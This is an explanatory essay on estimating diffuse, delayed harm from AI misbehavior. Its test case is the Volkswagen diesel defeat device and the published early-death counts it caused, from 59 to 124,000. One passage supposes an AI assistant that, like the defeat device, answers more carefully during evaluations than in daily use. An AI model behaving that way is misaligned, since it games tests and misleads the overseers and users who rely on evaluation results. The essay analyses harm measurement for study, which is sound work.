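# Estimating diffuse and delayed harm from AI misbehavior, with diesel-emissions death counts as the test case

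## Diffuse harm, delayed harm and the idea of a hidden excess

The Volkswagen emissions scandal, or Dieselgate, became public on September 18, 2015, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of cheating on federal pollution tests. Software in its diesel cars turned the emission controls fully on during official tests and weakened them in ordinary driving. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, gases that help form smog and fine particles, at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Four days later, Volkswagen (2015) said about eleven million vehicles worldwide were involved. Researchers have since estimated how many people die early from excess diesel exhaust, but they cannot identify which people those are.

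AI systems may do similar harm. An assistant that gives slightly poor health advice to millions of people, or a scoring program that is slightly unfair to one group, could leave many people worse off without any one of them being able to show it. Epidemiologists, who study the causes and spread of disease in populations, have methods for estimating such harm from pollution. The diesel case is a good test of whether those methods carry over to AI, because the misbehavior is well documented and the death counts are disputed.

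### How the cheating came to light

The most detailed account of the software is the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted in January 2017, when it agreed with the US Department of Justice to plead guilty to three criminal charges. In 2006 the company was designing a diesel engine for the American market, and supervisors realized they could not meet the stricter US limit on nitrogen oxides and still offer a car that enough people would buy. So engineers wrote software to detect the emissions test. US regulators test cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers in a laboratory, using a published pattern of speeds. The software ran the engine in a clean mode when it recognized that pattern and in a dirtier mode otherwise. In November 2006, after hearing objections from some engineers, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told the meeting, in substance, not to get caught.

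This kind of software, called a defeat device, makes a car's emission controls work better in an official test than on the road. In 2012, parts were failing in customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that the software was keeping the cars in the clean mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They made the software also check whether the steering wheel was turning, since nobody turns it during a test on rollers. Volkswagen added this check to older cars too, through an update that it described to regulators and customers as an improvement.

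The tests that exposed this were meant to find out, for European governments, whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test three cars in the United States. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), the engineers fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five Californian routes that included highways, city streets and hill roads. One car exceeded the US limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. The third stayed at or below the limit except on the hill roads.

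The two worst cars then both passed a test on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory. The second car emitted 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer there, but it had averaged 0.26 grams, about sixteen times as much, on a highway trip between California and Washington State. Cold engines could not explain the higher road emissions, since the road tests began with warm engines. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that both cars were Volkswagens.

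Three cars give little support for a general claim, and Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to those three. They had found a gap but not its cause. The ICCT passed the results to the EPA and the California regulator, whose staff ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than a year, the company answered with explanations and proposed fixes that left out the software. According to Volkswagen's *The Emissions Issue*, the company disclosed the defeat device on September 3, 2015. The figure of eleven million therefore comes from the company's own investigation rather than from extrapolating the road tests. Volkswagen sold these cars between 2008 and 2015, about 2.6 million of them in Germany (Chossière, 2017).

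### A harm without a list of victims

When the scandal broke, *How Many Deaths Did Volkswagen's Deception Cause in U.S.?* (Sanger-Katz and Schwartz, 2015) compared it with an ignition defect in General Motors cars, which investigators could tie to particular crashes that killed at least 124 people. The Volkswagen exhaust caused no comparable events to investigate. Peter Adams, an environmental engineer who helped the Associated Press make an early estimate of the deaths, said in *Dozens of deaths likely from VW pollution dodge* (Borenstein, 2015) that "we can't point out who died because of this policy", though some people probably had. Volkswagen replied that it had no confirmed reports of any actual health problem.

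Both statements can be true. Nitrogen oxides travel hundreds of miles and mix with the exhaust of every other vehicle. In describing a study of diesel emissions, IIASA (2017), an international research institute in Austria, notes that long-term exposure to the pollution they form is linked to stroke, heart disease, chronic lung disease and lung cancer. These diseases are common and have many causes, and doctors have no test that would trace a stroke to one carmaker. A confirmed report of the kind Volkswagen mentioned could therefore hardly exist, so its absence is very weak evidence that the exhaust was harmless.

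**Diffuse harm** consists of small added risks or losses spread across many people, so that no one can identify the individual victims. If each resident of a city of one million faces an extra one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal heart attack this year, about ten more people will die, and any resident could be among them.

**Delayed harm** appears long after the exposure that caused it. A lung cancer diagnosed today may be partly due to air the patient breathed twenty years ago. Much of the harm from diesel exhaust is probably both diffuse and delayed.

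**Exposure** is how much of a pollutant, or of an AI system's output or decisions, reaches a person. Someone whose bedroom faces a busy road is exposed to more exhaust than a neighbor at the back of the same building. Someone who asks a chatbot about every symptom is exposed to more of its medical advice than someone who uses it for recipes.

The **excess** is the amount by which actual emissions, or bad AI behavior, exceed a stated reference level. On its long highway trip, the second Volkswagen averaged about 0.26 grams per kilometer, about six times the US limit. The limit was therefore about 0.04 grams per kilometer, and the excess was about 0.22. The excess leaves out the first 0.04 grams because the law allowed them, though they may also do harm.

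The **counterfactual** is what would have happened without the exposure or the misbehavior. For the diesel cars, it could be the same cars driven the same distance while meeting the emissions limit, or it could be Volkswagen giving up on the American diesel market and its customers buying gasoline cars. Nobody can observe either, so researchers have to model the counterfactual or find a comparison group to stand in for it.

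### Two formulas

Epidemiologists usually begin by comparing two groups. The relative risk, or RR, is the rate of an outcome among exposed people divided by the rate among otherwise similar unexposed people:

RR = rate among the exposed ÷ rate among the unexposed

An RR of 1 means that the rates are the same, and anything above 1 means that the exposed group fares worse. From the RR follows the attributable fraction, which is the share of the exposed group's cases that the calculation assigns to the exposure:

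Attributable fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

If there are 110 deaths in an exposed group and 100 in an unexposed group of the same size, the RR is 110 ÷ 100, or 1.1. The attributable fraction is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%, which is the ten extra deaths out of 110. It is 9% rather than 10% because it is a share of the deaths in the exposed group. The calculation does not show which ten of the 110 deaths were the extra ones, and epidemiologists dispute whether the result should be read as "ten people whom the exposure killed".

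The two groups need to be otherwise similar. If the exposed group is also older or smokes more, the formula will count deaths caused by age or tobacco as deaths caused by the exposure. This distortion is called confounding.

Whether a harm has visible victims depends largely on the relative risk (RR). If an exposure makes a rare disease fifty times as common, the attributable fraction is 49 ÷ 50, or 98%, and a doctor who blames the exposure for a given case will nearly always be right. With an RR of 1.001, the fraction is about 0.1%, and a doctor who did the same would nearly always be wrong. But if everyone in a country with a million deaths a year had that exposure, 0.1% would still be about a thousand deaths. Harm on that scale can stay hidden even after the cheating is public, because no single death can be traced to it.

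### Two AI failures

The first AI failure considered here is degraded advice, in which an assistant gives worse answers than it could or should, and the user cannot tell. For example, it might reassure slightly too many people who should see a doctor about their symptoms. The second is biased decisions, in which an automated system systematically disadvantages one group with no relevant difference to justify it. A credit-scoring system might reject slightly too many good borrowers from that group.

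Thomas and Bartolo (2022), in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, draw on the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha to argue that algorithmic harm can build up as refinery waste does, through releases that each have little effect. They add that a direct causal link is hard to prove when systems are opaque and operate over long periods. The pollution analogy is a reason to look for such harm, but it doesn't show how large the harm is. Lists of known incidents don't show this either. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, worked from more than 200 recorded incidents and concedes that many AI harms never enter an incident database because they do not happen as separate events.

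In both cases, measuring an excess requires a baseline. For the diesel cars, the baseline was the legal limit, given in grams. For AI there are several possible baselines, and the choice can even determine whether the excess is positive or negative. Suppose that 1,000 people with worrying symptoms consult an AI assistant and 30 of them make the wrong decision, such as staying at home when they need a hospital. These figures, like the others in this table, are invented.

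| Reference level | Wrong decisions per 1,000 people | Excess of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The best available model | 20 | 10 more |
| The developer's stated standard | 25 | 5 more |
| A human adviser | 40 | 10 fewer |
| No advice at all | 60 | 30 fewer |

Over ten million such consultations, the same assistant causes 100,000 additional wrong decisions or prevents 300,000, and both figures are correct because they use different comparisons. A regulator checking whether the developer kept its word needs the second row, while a health service considering replacing its telephone nurses needs the third. Anyone asking whether AI has made the public sicker needs to know what these people would otherwise have done. Some of them would have used a search engine or asked a relative, and none of the four rows covers those alternatives.

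The Volkswagen case suggests another reference level: the system's own performance under test. The cars had a clean mode, so they could clearly have polluted less. The closest AI counterpart to a defeat device would be an assistant that answered more carefully during an evaluation than in daily use. The size of the excess does not depend on intent, so advice made worse by a careless update does the same damage as advice made worse on purpose.

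For the credit score, suppose the system wrongly refuses 12 of every 100 creditworthy applicants from one group and 10 of every 100 from everyone else. With everyone else as the reference, the RR is 1.2 and the attributable fraction is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, so about 17% of the group's wrongful refusals count as excess. If the developer had promised a gap of no more than one applicant in 100, half of that excess would be within the promised limit. If the loan officers whom the system replaced wrongly refused 15 of every 100 from the same group, the RR relative to them is 0.8, and the group is treated better than before but still worse than everyone else. "No advice at all" has no clear equivalent here, since a lender with no screening might lend to everybody or to nobody.

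AI developers already face this choice when they assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Of the thirteen organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred in some way to the competitor baseline. Williams and colleagues find this odd, and remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also point out that harm from bad health advice probably grows with the number of users. A company that lowers its safeguards to a rival's level therefore adds to the total harm, even if its model is no worse than the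 rival's.

A moving baseline can also hide an excess without any deceit. If each of five releases causes one more wrong decision per 1,000 people than the release before it, every comparison with the previous model shows an excess of one, but the fifth release causes five more than there were before the first. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the same argument about dangerous capabilities. When developers measure each new model against the riskiest ones already available, every model can look acceptable while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, avoids this problem, but it becomes harder to picture as the years pass and people's habits change.

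*MARIA* (2025), a proposed framework for assessing risk, recommends comparing a system with whatever it replaces, because the true outcomes of decisions are often delayed, expensive to collect or impossible to know. This comparison is easier than measuring those outcomes, but it yields a difference in performance, which takes further steps to convert into a number of people harmed.

### The links of the calculation

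In pollution research, each of those steps feeds into the next. Researchers measure how much more a car emits than it should, and multiply by the number of cars and the distance they travel. They model where the gas goes and how much of it, or of the particles it forms, people breathe. They then apply a concentration-response function, a formula that gives the change in relative risk for each added unit of a pollutant, and combine the result with the ordinary death rate. Small differences at each step multiply. Partly for that reason, and partly because researchers have counted different cars in different places, published figures vary widely. Kalaugher (2015) reported 59 early deaths in the United States in *Excess emissions from Volkswagen diesels could cause 59 early US deaths*. The research center CREA (2025) estimated 124,000 for suspect diesels of many makes in the EU and UK.

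An estimate for AI would need a counterpart to each link in the diesel estimate. The rate of bad answers or unfair decisions above a stated reference level, measured in real use as well as in tests, would replace grams per kilometer. The number of people who receive those answers and the number who act on them would replace the air model. The concentration-response function may be the hardest link to replace, because bad advice has no common unit like the microgram of particles, which is the same in every city. A wrong dose and a clumsy recipe both count as errors, though they can do very different amounts of harm. The estimate would also need the rate at which people come to the same harm anyway. It is an open question which of these links have a real counterpart for AI and how well their values are known.

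## Modelled estimates: from excess exhaust to a number of deaths

In *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles*, Chossière et al. (2017) worked through each of these links for the cars that Volkswagen sold in Germany with the defeat device. They estimated that the excess NOx these cars emitted between 2008 and 2015 caused about 1,200 early deaths across Europe. They published enough of their inputs for a reader to repeat much of the arithmetic by hand.

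Death certificates could not supply the total. Rigaud, Buekers and colleagues (2024) point out in *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* that even a lung cancer caused by smoking carries no clear mark of its cause. Researchers instead compare two versions of the same population over the same period, because comparing different years would mix in everything else that had changed. In the team's counterfactual, the same cars drove the same distance but emitted no more than the legal limit.

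### From the exhaust pipe to the air

The team first estimated how much nitrogen oxide the cars emitted on the road, using 21 measurements. Four came from Germany's motor transport authority, which had tested one car from each of four models. The other 17 came from the two Volkswagens that the West Virginia engineers had driven in California. Since the German cars had engines of several sizes, the team divided each measurement by the tested car's fuel consumption, which gave an average of 16 grams per liter of fuel. It then multiplied this average by each model's fuel consumption on German roads to get a fleet average of 0.85 grams per kilometer. The European limit for these cars, Euro 5, was 0.18 grams per kilometer, so the average excess was 0.67 grams per kilometer.

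EU law required cars to meet that limit only in the laboratory, but the team used it as the reference level because regulators had set no official figure for the road and had intended the limit to reduce actual air pollution. In road tests, cars from several other manufacturers have also exceeded the limit, though they had no known defeat device. Volkswagen's cars might therefore have exceeded 0.18 grams on the road even if the company had never cheated. The 1,200 deaths are an estimate of the harm from exceeding the limit, and the harm from the cheating itself could be smaller.

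For the distance driven, the researchers took the number of affected cars registered each year and used a model of the German car fleet to estimate how far cars of each age travel and when their owners scrap them. The total for 2008 to 2015 was 354 billion kilometers. Multiplying the two figures gives the excess:

0.67 grams per kilometer × 354 billion kilometers ≈ 237 billion grams, or 237 kilotonnes

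The published median for these Volkswagens' excess nitrogen oxide emissions over eight years is 240 kilotonnes. That is about as much as all passenger cars in Germany emitted in 2010, which the German environment agency put at about 230 kilotonnes.

Most of the estimated harm comes from fine particles, which form when nitrogen oxides from the exhaust react with ammonia in the air, much of it from farms. The particles are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Because the reaction takes time, they could form 100 to 200 kilometers or more from the car, Steven Barrett, one of the co-authors, told Chu (2017) in *Volkswagen's excess emissions will lead to 1,200 premature deaths in Europe*.

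The team tracked the gas with GEOS-Chem, a computer model of the atmosphere that divides Europe into cells of about 25 by 28 kilometers and calculates how wind, rain and chemical reactions change the air in each one. The researchers ran it with the weather of 2013, first without the excess, then with 72 and with 130 kilotonnes a year added in the places where German cars emit most. They attributed the difference between the runs to the Volkswagens. They interpolated for other amounts, assuming that doubling the excess doubles the added pollution, and checked that assumption with a run at 520 kilotonnes. The model overstated fine particles by about 11% on average compared with readings from German air monitors, and they corrected for that.

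### From the air to a relative risk

The team calculated exposure by multiplying the added pollution in each map cell by the number of residents over 30. It counted only that group because the health studies it relied on had followed adults of that age. For example, if a cell has 100,000 residents over 30 and the Volkswagens add 0.05 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter of air (µg/m³) for a year, the cell contributes 5,000 person-micrograms. The total over all cells and all eight years was 31 million person-micrograms.

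About two thirds of Europeans are over 30, or some 340 million people in the EU as it was then. Spread across them and over eight years, the total of 31 million person-micrograms averages about 0.011 µg/m³, too small a change for any doctor or air monitor to detect in one person's air.

The next step is the concentration-response function. Chossière and the co-authors used a log-linear one, in which the logarithm of the relative risk rises in a straight line with the concentration:

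RR = exp(βΔC)

ΔC is the added concentration in µg/m³, and β sets how steeply the risk rises. The team took its relative risk from a review of earlier studies by Hoek and colleagues, who had found that people exposed to 10 µg/m³ more fine particles die of cardiovascular disease at 1.11 times the rate of others. Putting these two numbers into the formula gives β:

1.11 = exp(β × 10)

β = ln(1.11) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.0104 per µg/m³

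Each additional microgram therefore raises the death rate by about 1%, the same figure Barrett gave Chu. For the average added exposure of 0.011 µg/m³, the relative risk is about 1.00012. If the function holds at such low doses, the Volkswagens account for roughly one in every 8,000 cardiovascular deaths among Europeans over 30 in those years.

### Repeating the calculation by hand

When βΔC is this small, exp(βΔC) is almost exactly 1 + βΔC. The extra deaths in a cell are then its population times the ordinary death rate times βΔC. If the ordinary rate is the same everywhere, the cells add up to a simple product:

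Deaths ≈ β × ordinary death rate × total exposure

This sum is the same whether a few people breathe a lot of the pollution or many people breathe a little, so researchers can estimate a diffuse harm without knowing anything about the individuals. Any unit for measuring bad advice would need the same property, so that ten units given to one person did as much expected harm as one unit given to each of ten people.

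Two of the three factors are already known, and the third is the rate at which people ordinarily die of cardiovascular disease. In Eurostat's *Cardiovascular diseases statistics*, the EU figure for 2017 is 368 circulatory deaths for every 100,000 people. With that rate, the product is

0.0104 × 0.00368 × 31,000,000 ≈ 1,190 deaths

This is almost exactly the published figure, but the match is partly luck. Eurostat's rate covers people of all ages, adjusted to a standard age structure, while the exposure total covers only people over 30, who die of heart disease far more often than children do. A better rate would divide the deaths by the population over 30. Circulatory diseases caused about 1.91 million deaths in the EU in 2015 (OECD, 2018), and nearly all of these would have been people over 30. Dividing by about 340 million people gives roughly 560 deaths per 100,000, which raises the estimate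 to about 1,800 deaths, about 50% more than in the study.

Three differences in method explain part of the gap, but none seems large enough to remove 600 deaths. The team used a separate death rate for each country, whereas an EU average is the wrong weight for exposure concentrated in Germany and its neighbors. The team also subtracted a small number of deaths for a fall in ozone. Finally, the median of a thousand simulated results need not equal the product of the middle values of the inputs. Working backward from the published exposure and deaths gives an ordinary death rate of about 380 per 100,000, which is close to the rate for the whole population. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the World Health Organization death rates that the team used, which must have been well below 560 for the over-30s. The higher figure is still well within the study's uncertainty range.

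Because the particles form far from the cars, most of the deaths occur outside Germany. The median estimates are 500 deaths in Germany, 160 in Poland, 84 in France and 72 in the Czech Republic, with the rest in other countries.

### When the deaths occur

The formula gives the number of deaths but not their dates. A heart attack may occur soon after exposure to polluted air, while lung disease develops slowly. The team assumed that 30% of the deaths from one year's exposure occur in that same year, 50% are spread evenly over years two to five, and 20% over years six to twenty. If exhaust from 2015 leads to 100 deaths, 30 occur in 2015, 12 or 13 in each of the next four years, and one or two in each year from 2020 to 2034.

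These percentages come from a committee's judgment. In 2004 the EPA had proposed a slower schedule, with 20% of the effect in the first year and 30% in the last fifteen years. Its scientific advisers replied that the evidence, though still very uncertain, suggested more of the effect comes early, and they recommended the 30-50-20 split. Walton reprints their letter in *Development of proposals for cessation lag(s) for use in total impact calculations*, a working paper for the British government's advisers on air pollution.

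The evidence is thin, Walton explains, because everyone breathes some polluted air all the time, so exposure has no clear start or finish. Also, cities that are dirtier today were usually dirtier in the past, so researchers who find more deaths there cannot easily tell whether last year's air or the air of twenty years ago is responsible. The schedule also does not quite fit the Volkswagen case. The EPA's advisers were asked how fast deaths fall after pollution falls, which Walton calls the cessation lag, but Chossière needed to know how fast deaths rise after pollution rises. Walton notes that the two delays may differ.

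As the advisers told the EPA, a different schedule moves deaths between years without changing the total. It does change their monetary value, because economists give less weight to costs further in the future. When the EPA tried other schedules in its assessment of the Clean Air Act, the monetary benefits ranged from 22% below its main estimate to 16% above it. Changing the concentration-response function had a larger effect.

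### A thousand versions of the same calculation

The estimate of 1,200 deaths has a 95% range of 130 to 2,800, which the researchers produced by Monte Carlo simulation. For each uncertain input, they specified which values were possible and how likely each one was. For the relative risk, for instance, values near 1.11 were the most likely, and values toward either end of its range were less likely. A computer then drew one value at random for every input and calculated the number of deaths. It did this 1,000 times. The middle result was about 1,200, and 95% of the results lay between 130 and 2,800.

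The inputs contribute very unequally to that range:

| Quantity | Central value | 95% range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven, 2008–2015 | 354 billion km | 349 to 360 billion km | 1.03 |
| Correction for the air model's error in fine particles | divide by 1.11 | divide by 0.85 to 1.91 | 2.2 |
| Added risk of death per 10 µg/m³ | 11% | 5% to 16% | 3.2 |
| Nitrogen oxides per liter of fuel | 16 g | 5 to 28 g | 5.6 |
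| *Resulting excess* | 240 kilotonnes | 28 to 440 kilotonnes | 16 |
| *Resulting early deaths* | 1,200 | 130 to 2,800 | 22 |

The range for deaths is narrower than the product of the separate ranges because the computer drew each input independently, so a draw with very high emissions rarely also has a very high relative risk.

The road measurements have the widest range of any input, and subtracting the legal limit increases the ratio between the high and low ends. At the low end, the cars emit only a little more than the limit allows, so little is left after the subtraction. A factor of less than six in emissions therefore becomes a factor of sixteen in the excess. An AI estimate would have the same difficulty whenever the reference level is close to the system's actual performance. If an assistant causes between 26 and 34 wrong decisions per 1,000 users and the developer's standard is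 25, the error rate is known fairly well, but the excess could be anywhere from one to nine per 1,000.

The 21 measurements are also weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because they come from only six cars, and 17 of them come from two cars built for the American market. The team assumed that these cars were representative of the 2.6 million sold in Germany. In each draw, it also applied a single emissions figure to the entire fleet, and it let that figure vary as widely as the individual measurements did. That is arguably too cautious in one respect, because differences between trips largely cancel out over millions of cars. If the 21 measurements had been a random sample of German driving, they would have narrowed the fleet average to roughly 13 to 19 grams per liter rather than 5 to 28. But they were not a random sample, and even the wider range may be centered on the wrong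 value, since it is built around the average of six cars. More road tests of ordinary German cars would have improved the estimate more than a better model of the atmosphere.

### What the range leaves out

A simulation of this kind covers only the uncertainties built into it. The largest omission is the direct effect of nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. Some studies have linked the gas to early death independently of the particles it helps to form, but researchers disagree about which diseases it affects and how strongly. Chossière left this effect out of the main estimate and calculated it separately. Including it would add about 1,300 deaths, 1,200 of them in Germany, and roughly double the total. Most of the deaths would then be in Germany, whereas the main estimate puts most of them in other countries. The range of 130 to 2,800 excludes the direct effect, which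 was set to zero in all 1,000 draws.

The team also treated all fine particles as equally harmful, which is standard practice. Particles formed from nitrogen oxides are mostly ammonium nitrate, whereas the health studies followed people who breathed the ordinary mixture of city air. The estimate is therefore too high if ammonium nitrate is less toxic than that mixture, and too low if it is more toxic. Other simplifications probably matter less. The researchers assumed that traffic patterns stayed the same throughout the period and that owners of small and large diesels drove equally far, though survey data showed differences of less than 5% in distance driven. They also left out nonfatal illness, which usually makes up less than a tenth of the cost of air pollution.

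By contrast, the excess nitrogen oxides from the Volkswagens lowered ground-level ozone, which irritates the lungs, in almost every country they reached, with an exception in the Alps between Switzerland and Austria. Nitrogen oxides can raise or lower ozone, depending on what else is in the air. Ozone forms when they react in sunlight with organic vapors, such as those from solvents and fuel. Where nitrogen oxides are already plentiful and the vapors are scarce, as in much of Europe, adding more nitrogen oxides uses up the reactive molecules that the process needs, so less ozone forms.

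So the cheating probably prevented a few deaths as well as causing many. The team estimated 28 prevented deaths, using a relative risk of 1.04 for every ten parts per billion of ozone, and had already subtracted them from the total. Using a newer study, which linked ozone to deaths from circulatory as well as respiratory disease, would raise the number prevented to 78 and lower the total to about 1,000. Either way, the offset is small compared with the harm from particles. Still, an estimate of net harm has to include the benefits of the misbehavior, even unintended ones. A tally of an AI assistant's bad answers would likewise have to count improved answers if whatever made some answers worse also made others better.

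### Years of life and money

In a count of deaths, someone who dies a week early counts the same as someone who dies thirty years early, so the researchers also estimated the total years of life lost. They divided the deaths among age groups and multiplied the number in each group by the remaining life expectancy at that age. The total was 13,000 years, or about 11 years per death. That average is fairly low because cardiovascular disease mostly kills older people.

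They then converted the harm into money, in two ways, and arrived at €3.5 billion and €1.9 billion for the same deaths.

The first figure uses the value of a statistical life, which OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* defines through what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay €36.50 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay €3.65 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. The value of a statistical life is then €3.65 million, which is not a price for any particular person's life. Economists estimate it from surveys or from real choices, such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs or how much people spend on helmets.

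The second figure uses the value of a life-year, which puts a price on each year lost instead of each death. The team set it at €133,000. A simple multiplication shows why the two methods disagree:

1,200 deaths × €3.65 million ≈ €4.4 billion

13,000 life-years × €133,000 ≈ €1.7 billion

The published totals are somewhat closer together than these. The team adjusted both values for income in each year, converted costs from different years into 2015 euros at 3% a year, and reported the median of the simulated results. The totals still differ mainly because it takes about 27 lost years at €133,000 each to reach €3.65 million, and the average death in this study involves only 11. The two methods would give about the same value for a road death in middle age, but they differ for air pollution because its victims are mostly old.

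Choosing between the two methods is partly an ethical question. The value of a statistical life, as the team applied it, counts the death of an 85-year-old the same as the death of a child. A review for the British government, *Is it possible to derive a context-free Value of a Life Year* (2020), states the opposing principle that equal gains in life expectancy should count equally, whoever receives them. On that view, saving someone who has forty years left does more good than saving someone who has five. OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises against compromising by using a lower value of a statistical life for older people, because the evidence on how the value changes with age is too weak. The EEA, the EU's environment agency, still reports both figures. Its 2024 briefing put the average cost of air pollution from large industrial sites at either €268 billion or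 €428 billion a year, depending on the method.

The value assigned to each death also changes as economists collect more data. Chossière's value of a statistical life came from a 2012 OECD report, which recommended a figure for the EU equivalent to $5.1 million in 2022 prices. The OECD now recommends $8.4 million, after a review that included more recent studies and added evidence from real choices to the surveys. At the new value, the €3.5 billion would become about €5.8 billion for the same number of deaths. Cost estimates for two harms, whether from cars or from software, are comparable only if they use the same value of a statistical life.

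The disagreement hardly matters for some decisions. Germany had ordered Volkswagen to repair the 2.4 million affected cars still on the road. The team estimated that without any repair these cars would cause another 2,900 early deaths over their remaining years of use, and that a recall completed by the end of 2016 would prevent 2,700 of them. Using the lower of the two valuations, the recall was worth €4.4 billion. Its cost was about €240 million, or €100 per car, including an hour of the owner's time but not any extra fuel the repaired cars might use. The recall would have been worthwhile at any cost below about €1,800 per car.

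That conclusion holds even at the bottom of the 95% range for the death count, where the benefit is €490 million, about twice the cost. The weak point is the assumption that the repair would bring every car down to the legal limit, because the team had no reliable data on how well it worked. If the repair removed only half of the excess emissions, the central estimate of the benefit would be €2.2 billion, still nine times the cost. If the true harm was also at the bottom of the range, the recall would only just break even.

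## Why death counts for excess diesel emissions range from 59 to 124,000

Published counts of early deaths from excess diesel exhaust differ by a factor of about two thousand, mostly because researchers counted different vehicles, in different places, over different years. Even after allowing for this, researchers differ by a factor of two or more over how many deaths each tonne of exhaust causes, and they do not all define "excess" the same way.

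The smallest counts are for the United States, where Volkswagen sold about 482,000 of the affected cars. Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, attributed 59 early deaths to these cars' excess emissions between 2008 and 2015. Chossière, who worked with Barrett on the later German study, compares that result with two others. Holland and colleagues (2015) estimated 46 American deaths. Oldenkamp and colleagues (2016) also estimated 59 for the United States, and 5,000 for Volkswagens across Europe.

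The larger counts cover many makes. *Country- and manufacturer-level attribution of air quality impacts* (Chossière, Malina and colleagues) extended the German work to the diesel cars of ten carmaker groups across Europe, and estimated 2,700 deaths for 2015 alone. *Impacts and mitigation of excess diesel NOx emissions* (Anenberg, Miller and colleagues, 2017) added vans, trucks and buses, covered eleven markets including China and India, and estimated 38,000 deaths for the same year. CREA's *Health impacts of diesel vehicles suspected of using prohibited defeat devices* estimated 124,000 deaths from sixteen years of driving in the EU and the UK.

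ClientEarth, an environmental group that campaigns through the courts, commissioned CREA's study. It had already sent legal complaints about diesel vehicles with excess emissions to the French, German and British governments, according to CREA's *124,000 premature deaths in EU and UK so far* (2025). ClientEarth therefore had an interest in a high number, which is a reason to check the method closely but not evidence of a mistake.

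| Estimate | Vehicles | Period | Reference level | Early deaths (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland and colleagues | Volkswagens in the US | To 2015 | – | 46 |
| Barrett and colleagues | Volkswagens in the US | 2008–2015 | The cars' own laboratory results | 59 (10 to 150) |
| Chossière | Volkswagens in Germany | 2008–2015 | Legal limit | 1,200 (130 to 2,800) |
| Chossière and colleagues | Diesel cars of ten groups in Europe | 2015 | Legal limit | 2,700 (660 to 5,500) |
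| Oldenkamp and colleagues | Volkswagens in Europe | To 2015 | Legal limit | 5,000 |
| Anenberg and colleagues | Diesel cars, vans, trucks and buses in 11 markets | 2015 | Legal limit | 38,000 (23,000 to 47,000) |
| CREA | Suspect diesels of many makes in the EU and UK | 2009–2024 | About twice the legal limit | 124,000 (75,000 to 216,000) |

### Different vehicles, places and years

The count of 1,200 deaths from German cars is about twenty times the count of 59 American deaths because the German cars' excess emissions were about 6.5 times as large and each tonne caused about three times as many deaths. By the end of 2015 the German cars had driven 354 billion kilometers and the American ones about 40 billion. The German excess per kilometer was smaller, at 0.67 grams against 0.91, mainly because European law allowed higher emissions.

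Trucks and buses account for much of the rise to 38,000. They emitted 76% of the excess worldwide (Gill, 2017, *Major new study quantifies health and environmental impacts*). In the United States, ICCT (2017) put the deaths from all excess diesel emissions at 1,100 in 2015, with heavy vehicles causing ten times as many as light ones. The EU was the exception, because Europeans had bought so many diesel cars that light vehicles caused six of every ten deaths there. About 80% of the 38,000 deaths occurred in China, India and the EU.

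The top of the range around the worldwide figure of 38,000 is twice the bottom, whereas the top of the range for German Volkswagens is 22 times the bottom. The narrower range does not mean that the worldwide figure is better known, because Anenberg and colleagues included only the uncertainty in the concentration-response functions, while Chossière's range also covers the emissions and the air model.

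CREA's total works out at about 7,750 deaths a year, and scope doesn't explain much of the difference. The ten groups in the 2015 study accounted for more than 90% of new car registrations in Europe, so CREA could not have added many carmakers. CREA also left out older diesels, which produced 47% of the excess in that study, and used a reference level more favorable to the carmakers. Both choices should bring its yearly figure below 2,700. Sales of the newer cars continued after 2015, which would raise the figure somewhat. Even so, a result nearly three times as high suggests that CREA assigns more deaths to each tonne of exhaust.

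### Deaths per kilotonne

Dividing the deaths by the excess nitrogen oxides removes most differences in the number of vehicles and the distance they drove:

| Estimate | Excess, kilotonnes | Early deaths | Deaths per kilotonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holland and colleagues, US | 45.1 | 46 | 1.0 |
| Barrett and colleagues, US | 36.7 | 59 | 1.6 |
| Oldenkamp and colleagues, US | 33.8 | 59 | 1.7 |
| Chossière and colleagues, ten groups in Europe | 689 | 2,700 | 4 |
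| Chossière, German Volkswagens | 240 | 1,200 | 5.1 |
| Anenberg and colleagues, 11 markets | 4,600 | 38,000 | 8.3 |
| Oldenkamp and colleagues, Europe | 491.7 | 5,000 | 10.2 |

The three American death totals are closer to each other than the calculations behind them are. Holland and colleagues estimated the most exhaust but the fewest deaths, so their estimate of deaths per kilotonne is about 40% lower than the other two. The totals would also look similar if two errors partly cancelled.

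The gap between the American and German rates mostly has physical causes. Chossière attributes it to Europe's denser population and to air in which nitrogen oxides form particles more readily. Together, these two causes meant that a kilotonne from German cars led to about six times as much exposure to fine particles. In the American study, 36.7 kilotonnes added 0.78 million person-micrograms of exposure, or about 21,000 per kilotonne. In the German study, 240 kilotonnes added 31 million, or about 129,000 per kilotonne.

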